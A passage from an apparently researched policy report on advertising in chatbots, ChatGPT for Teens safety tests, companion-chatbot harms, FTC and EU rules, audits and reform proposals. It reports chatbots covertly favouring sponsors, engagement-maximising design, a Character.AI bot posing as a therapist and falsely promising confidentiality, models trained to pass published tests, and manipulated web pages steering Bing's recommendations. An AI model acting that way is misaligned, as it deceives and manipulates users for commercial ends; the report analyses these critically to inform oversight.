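The fall in hotlines is probably too large to be chance. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The rise in the last row is an improvement. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused either change. The institute did not measure how closely its scorers agreed.

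Its test of alerts to parents is open to a different objection. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay explains only part of the result. A parent who links an account in an emergency would presumably not expect a delay.

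Free accounts registered to 13-year-olds showed no advertisements, as OpenAI promises, but they often showed product recommendations with photographs, prices and links to buy. Even if no company paid for these recommendations, a child would see much the same thing as in an advertisement.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said ChatGPT for Teens "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old version (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The evidence on friendship and roleplay supports this. Its "Unacceptable" rating is less useful for comparing businesses, because Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page gives Grok the same rating. A parent could not tell from the rating alone that ChatGPT for Teens refuses sexual roleplay while Grok has a "Spicy" mode.

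### OpenAI's own scores for sexual content

In August, OpenAI began publishing separate tests of how its models respond to under-18s. The tests use difficult examples drawn from real conversations, including some with people trying to get round the rules, and measure the share of answers that follow OpenAI's policy for teenagers. On sexual content, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of OpenAI's two new models, scored 0.984. The June version of the previous model had scored 0.962, but the difference was not statistically significant.

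Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored 0.904. Taken at face value, failures on these difficult cases rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. But the test may have changed, because the section on under-18s, called "Disallowed Content" in August, is called "Safe Completions" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. OpenAI also warned in August that scores from different reports are generally not comparable. The drop is a serious warning if the test was the same, but otherwise it is weak evidence.

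Neither score measures the share of teenagers who see sexual content. The examples are much harder than ordinary chats, and OpenAI ran the August tests without the extra filters that protect users in practice. OpenAI says another new model, GPT-6 Astra, applies its limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The institute's tests ended on 28 September, before the October update, so its finding that ChatGPT refused all sexual roleplay may not hold for the newer Luna. Repeating the roleplay prompts would be an easy way to check.

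### Separating harm from distress that users bring

Research has not settled whether romantic chatbots harm adults. Neither the study of logs from troubled chats nor the 21-day companion trial described earlier assigned people to have sexual conversations with a chatbot.

Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so a survey would find many lonely users even if the product were harmless. It would also find many if the product were helping them, provided they were lonely enough to begin with.

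A company ready to launch an adult mode could run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. It would invite adults who had asked for the feature, measure their loneliness, relationships and mental health, and then give a random half access immediately and the rest access six months later. Because everyone in the study wanted the feature and was assigned to a group at random, the two groups should start with similar levels of distress.

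Suppose 20% of each group were severely lonely at the start, and after six months the figure is 25% among those still waiting for access. If it is 26% among those with access, nearly all the loneliness had other causes. If it is 31%, access probably caused the extra six points, while 19% would mean the feature had helped. The researchers should count everyone originally given access, including people who quit, because people upset by the product may be the first to leave.

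The study could also divide the people with access into four groups. One group would get erotic stories from an ordinary assistant, one a companion that expresses affection without sexual talk, one both, and one neither. If harm appeared only in the groups with an affectionate companion, a company could sell erotica safely by leaving out the companion. If harm appeared only in the groups with sexual content, that content would matter more than the attachment Steyer is concerned about.

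Detecting rare harms requires a large study. If 1% of people would have a crisis within six months without access, and access raised that to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many people, but OpenAI could do so quickly. The trial would have to exclude people at immediate risk of suicide, who may be the ones a companion harms most, so OpenAI would also need to monitor complaints and emergencies carefully after any wider release.

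## Laws, company promises and outside checks

Supporters and critics of advertising in chatbots both want safeguards. They disagree about whether laws, promises and audits would still work once a company could earn a lot by getting round them. A company could hide a payment for a recommendation, train its model to bring up products more often, keep people talking longer than is good for them, or pass on what they said. A safeguard that catches one of these practices may miss the others.

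### A hidden sponsored answer under American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices.

If a mattress company secretly paid for a place in ChatGPT's answers, Section 5 would very probably apply. FTC staff describe a similar case in a guide to advertisements that resemble the content around them. A paint company pays a home improvement show for a video in which the show's expert builder recommends the company's wood stain. Viewers would think this was the builder's honest opinion, so they must be told about the payment before they play the video. The FTC takes the same view of paid results that look like ordinary search results, according to JD Supra.

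Under the guide, a disguised advertisement is deceptive even if all its claims are true. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that models favoured sponsors without stating anything false. A deceptive first contact can also break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth, so a "Sponsored" notice that appeared only at checkout could come too late.

Generated pictures are harder to judge. FTC staff see no need for disclosure when characters in a video game drink a sponsor's brand, because players probably don't care why it is there. They do require disclosure when the pictures in a magazine article about great kitchens mostly promote the sponsor's cabinets. A sponsored coffee machine in a kitchen drawn by ChatGPT might or might not need a disclosure, depending on whether the user wanted ideas for a renovation or a cartoon background.

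Section 5 is weakest where nobody pays for a particular answer. If managers release a model because it talks about products more, there is no sponsor to disclose, and the FTC would have to rely on OpenAI's promise that advertising does not influence answers. That promise is an express claim. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC presumes such claims to be material. When a company only implies a claim, the FTC often needs surveys or other evidence of what people understood. A company that has promised nothing is therefore harder to pursue than OpenAI, so cautious companies have a reason to promise less.

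Penalties are also slow. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It must first obtain an order, and it can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

A fine of that size might be about right for a large chatbot company. Steering that earned 50 cents a year from each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users would bring in $550 million. If regulators had a 10% chance of catching it, they would need to fine the company $5.5 billion for each year of steering to cancel the expected gain.

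### What the FTC has done about chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to demand information about companion chatbots from seven companies. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test companions for safety, protect children and make money from engagement. *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (PPC Land) reports that the resolution behind the orders also covers advertising and gave the companies 45 days to reply.

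This kind of inquiry, under Section 6(b) of the Act, lets the FTC demand internal information without accusing anyone. It usually ends in a staff report and often takes years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the report was forthcoming and would inform enforcement, though he signalled that enforcement would start cautiously. The FTC had not published the report by early December.

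The inquiry could obtain records that outside researchers never see, such as targets for daily use. It is less likely to answer questions about advertising in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's responses were due months before the first advertisement appeared there.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed ideological goals (*Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Under the proposal, a company might avoid deception by making clear that it puts other aims ahead of what users asked for. The same reasoning would cover a shopping assistant with an undisclosed commercial aim, and Sayyed argues that the FTC must apply the principle to every undisclosed aim or to none.

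Sayyed also objects that "accuracy" has no clear meaning when someone wants advice about a marriage. This is a good objection, but it is weaker for shopping, where anyone can check which of two identical lamps costs less. He adds that the FTC traditionally looks closely before acting against cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves. Chatbots are cheap and often used, but they may be hard for users to judge. In the book experiment, only 22% of readers reported any bias when a chatbot was openly persuading them.

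Public comments closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still in consultation. Even a final version would not be binding law.

It is unclear how willing the FTC is to take enforcement action. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI company, partly because of the burden the order imposed, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But it has acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Workado over claims about what their AI could do. In September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The article links the investigation to wider fears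 about AI safety and does not mention advertising.

### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

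People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) stresses that they do not have to wait for a regulator to act.

SB 243 would do little to limit ordinary design that encourages engagement. People in OpenAI's trial with MIT used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day on average, so a reminder after three hours would reach only the heaviest users. The law also would not stop a companion chatbot from making someone feel guilty for saying goodbye. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The law also has no rule on paid recommendations.

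Its protections for children depend on what the operator knows. A court might well decide that a company knows enough once its chatbot has acknowledged a user's stated age, as ChatGPT did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

New York and Connecticut also have laws that affect companion chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She warns that conflicting rules would be costly to follow without protecting children, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to age checks and bans. OpenAI's trouble with age checks supports part of her case, but parental controls can fail too, as the missing alerts in tests of ChatGPT for Teens showed.

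The FTC's proposed policy could also weaken state laws, since it claims that federal law overrides those that conflict with it. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress could override them. Sayyed also points out that a company can usually both obey a state law and disclose what it has done.

### European rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans showing search results without disclosing payment for a higher ranking. Its definition of ranking covers any way of making a product more prominent, whatever the technology, so an answer that names one mattress first would probably count. Regulators do not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision, so the rule is easier to apply than Section 5. But like Section 5, it does not readily cover a model that favours some products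 when nobody has paid for the ranking.

The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. They must keep a public library of advertisements, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. These duties would provide much of what critics want from ChatGPT, but they would apply only to the parts of it that the Commission designates. A company can argue that a private chat is neither a platform nor a search engine.

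Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that causes such harm by exploiting someone's age, disability or economic situation. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that promotes payday loans to people in desperate need of money might break them. One that slightly favours a particular mattress would not, even if it affected millions of buyers, because each would lose so little.

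The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This will do little to limit persuasion, since such a label had no effect in the British experiment with political chatbots.

The European Commission announced that a further ban, on AI apps that undress people in photographs, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It does not stop companies from offering erotic text to adults. The ban should work best against companies that sell undressing apps openly, since someone who runs a modified model on their own computer is much harder to find.

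Privacy law can reach companion apps as well. Italy fined Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks, according to Mills.

### What a company's promise is worth

OpenAI's promises differ in how easily anyone outside the company can check them.

| Promise | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Advertisements are labelled and stay outside the answer | Any user |
| At least one paid plan has no advertisements | Any user |
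| Advertisements do not influence answers | Researchers can look for large effects, but only OpenAI can see all the training and release records |
| OpenAI does not sell user data to advertisers | OpenAI, its advertisers, or a regulator that can demand documents |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | OpenAI, or a regulator that can demand documents |

The most important promises are also the hardest to check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that ad labels cannot show users whether a company has adjusted the answer above the ad.

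A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it, as OpenAI openly did with its rule on health advertising. Deception law does not usually stop a company from announcing a new policy for the future, but using data it collected under an older, stricter promise would be riskier.

EPIC argues that voluntary commitments have already failed. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, and EPIC says all of them fell short. The MIT Technology Review article EPIC cites was less harsh. It credited the companies with better safety testing but found no meaningful transparency or accountability.

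A company's promises may also have to hold after it fails. Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and plans to sell its assets, including users' conversations. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

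The company argues that its privacy policy permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A Justice Department official and 39 states asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

The opening bid in a bankrupt chatbot startup's auction of user data was $10 million. State attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The bid values each account at 48 cents at most. The auction was due on 1 December, and on 2 December the company was still poised to sell the data (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

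American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data mainly when the company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer, so the policy's wording matters. OpenAI's promise never to sell user data to advertisers would not by itself cover a sale of the whole business to a new owner.

### Libraries, researcher access, audits and tests before release

A public advertisement library would show which companies advertise in ChatGPT, when they started and what their advertisements contain. Researchers need those dates to test whether a brand appears in more answers after it begins to advertise. For a chatbot, the library should also include the context hints that advertisers supply, because a list of targeted ages and regions would not reveal that a lender had asked to appear beside conversations about rent arrears. Running a library is cheap, but advertisers would object that rivals could copy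 their strategies. The library would not contain ChatGPT's answers, so it could not show by itself whether they were steered towards advertisers.

Access to data about real users would fill another gap. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements, but the sock puppet audit behind such work had to use simulated accounts. Records from real users could show whether people in poorer areas see more advertisements for expensive loans. The main objection is privacy, because removing a name from a conversation about an illness or a divorce may not hide who wrote it. OpenAI could run the researchers' calculations itself and release only totals, but the researchers would then have to trust the company they were studying.

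An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could see both the answers and the records, and the answers would be cheaper to check. If ChatGPT recommends a brand about 20% of the time, estimating the effect of advertising to within one percentage point takes about 12,300 answers with advertising and the same number without. At an invented cost of 0.3 cents per answer, that is about $74 per brand, or $7,400 for 100 brands. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about five of the 100 would look suspicious by chance, so the auditor would have to retest the brands that looked suspicious.

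Records are more expensive to audit, because someone has to read training rewards, release decisions and managers' targets. Companies will resist showing these to outsiders. The auditor's independence is also in doubt if the company chooses and pays it, as happens under the Digital Services Act. A regulator could choose the auditor instead and have the company pay.

Tests before release would catch a problem earlier. OpenAI could ask each new model and the one it replaces the same questions, then compare how often they mention something for sale when nobody asked. It could also repeat the flight and payday loan tests with sponsors in the system prompt. If the new model did worse, OpenAI would have to fix it or explain the change before release.

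The main drawback of testing before release is delay. A company could also train its model to pass a published test, so an outside body would need to keep some questions secret. A test before release cannot catch later changes to the system prompt, so auditors would have to repeat the test on the live product.

### Hitzig's alternatives

Zoë Hitzig's resignation essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, proposes three ways to keep chatbots widely available while limiting the incentive to manipulate users.

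The first is a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work they once paid people to do, with the money supporting free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom companies already pay into a fund that keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas. If businesses provided half of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate, a 12% surcharge would replace the $3 billion from advertising. Replacing that money would weaken the motive to steer answers. But if only OpenAI charged it, some customers would move to a cheaper rival, so a government would probably have to impose it on every provider. The surcharge would also fall far short of the $100 billion that OpenAI hopes to earn from advertising by 2030.

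Hitzig's second option would allow advertising but add a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding powers. The board would decide which conversations a company may use to target advertisements, which policy changes are significant and what users must be told. Germany already requires large companies to give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards, and Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on content, though she notes that critics doubt how well that works.

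Such a board could have blocked OpenAI's looser rule on health advertising, or at least made the company defend it. It could still miss a model trained to favour products, because the powers Hitzig lists concern data and disclosure. The board would also need power over training and release decisions.

Choosing the users' representatives would also be difficult. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if at least 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users did. Most of those who voted wanted to keep the voting system, but the result wasn't binding and Facebook abolished it.

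Hitzig's third option is to give control of users' data to a trust or cooperative that must act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may use their records. They also set its policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board to review requests. A trust that owned Character.AI's chat logs could have kept them out of the bankruptcy sale.

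The trust would have less effect on advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI must process the current conversation to reply, and that conversation is enough to choose a contextual advertisement. The trust could restrict the use of old chats, but few people would want to approve each use separately, and many would soon agree without thinking.

### Treating advertising as an intervention

Labels and libraries work best for advertisements that people can point to. Qiu and Mei propose a broader standard, which they call trustworthy commercial intervention. Any commercial influence on an answer should be ethically acceptable and meet three practical conditions:

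- **Identification:** users, auditors or regulators can tell that someone intervened, and where.
- **Influence estimation:** they can find out what the answer would have been otherwise.
- **Contestability:** they can discount the influence, opt out of it or reverse its effects.

If a mattress company had paid to influence ChatGPT's answer to the person with a sore back, ChatGPT might disclose the payment, show how often such payments change its recommendation, and offer to answer again without that influence. Users can also contest an answer themselves, in a crude way, by asking for a neutral table, as customers did in the flight tests.

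The standard also covers steps that happen before the chatbot writes anything. Suppose an AI travel agent searches booking site A half the time and site B the other half. A hotel listed only on A is chosen in 20% of the searches there, so its overall chance is 10%. If A pays the agent's operator to have it search A 90% of the time, the hotel's chance rises to 18%, even though the agent compares A's hotels fairly. An auditor who read only the final recommendations would find nothing wrong.

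Qiu and Mei recommend disclosure for paid influence and competition law for companies that favour their own products. They treat material that outsiders plant for a chatbot to read as a security problem. In one study they cite, manipulated web pages made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times more likely to recommend a particular camera. Anthropic's promise to carry no advertisements would not protect Claude's users from this kind of manipulation.

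The main objection is that nobody has defined a neutral answer. Models already favour some brands because of their training data, and the same question can produce different answers. Comparing a chatbot's answers with and without a sponsor in the system prompt costs very little. But if the commercial influence came from training, the company would have to train a second model without it, which could be extremely expensive for a large model.

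Qiu and Mei present their proposal as a starting point and do not prove that the influence is always measurable. They also leave out the special problems of medical, legal and financial advice, where a biased answer could do the most damage.
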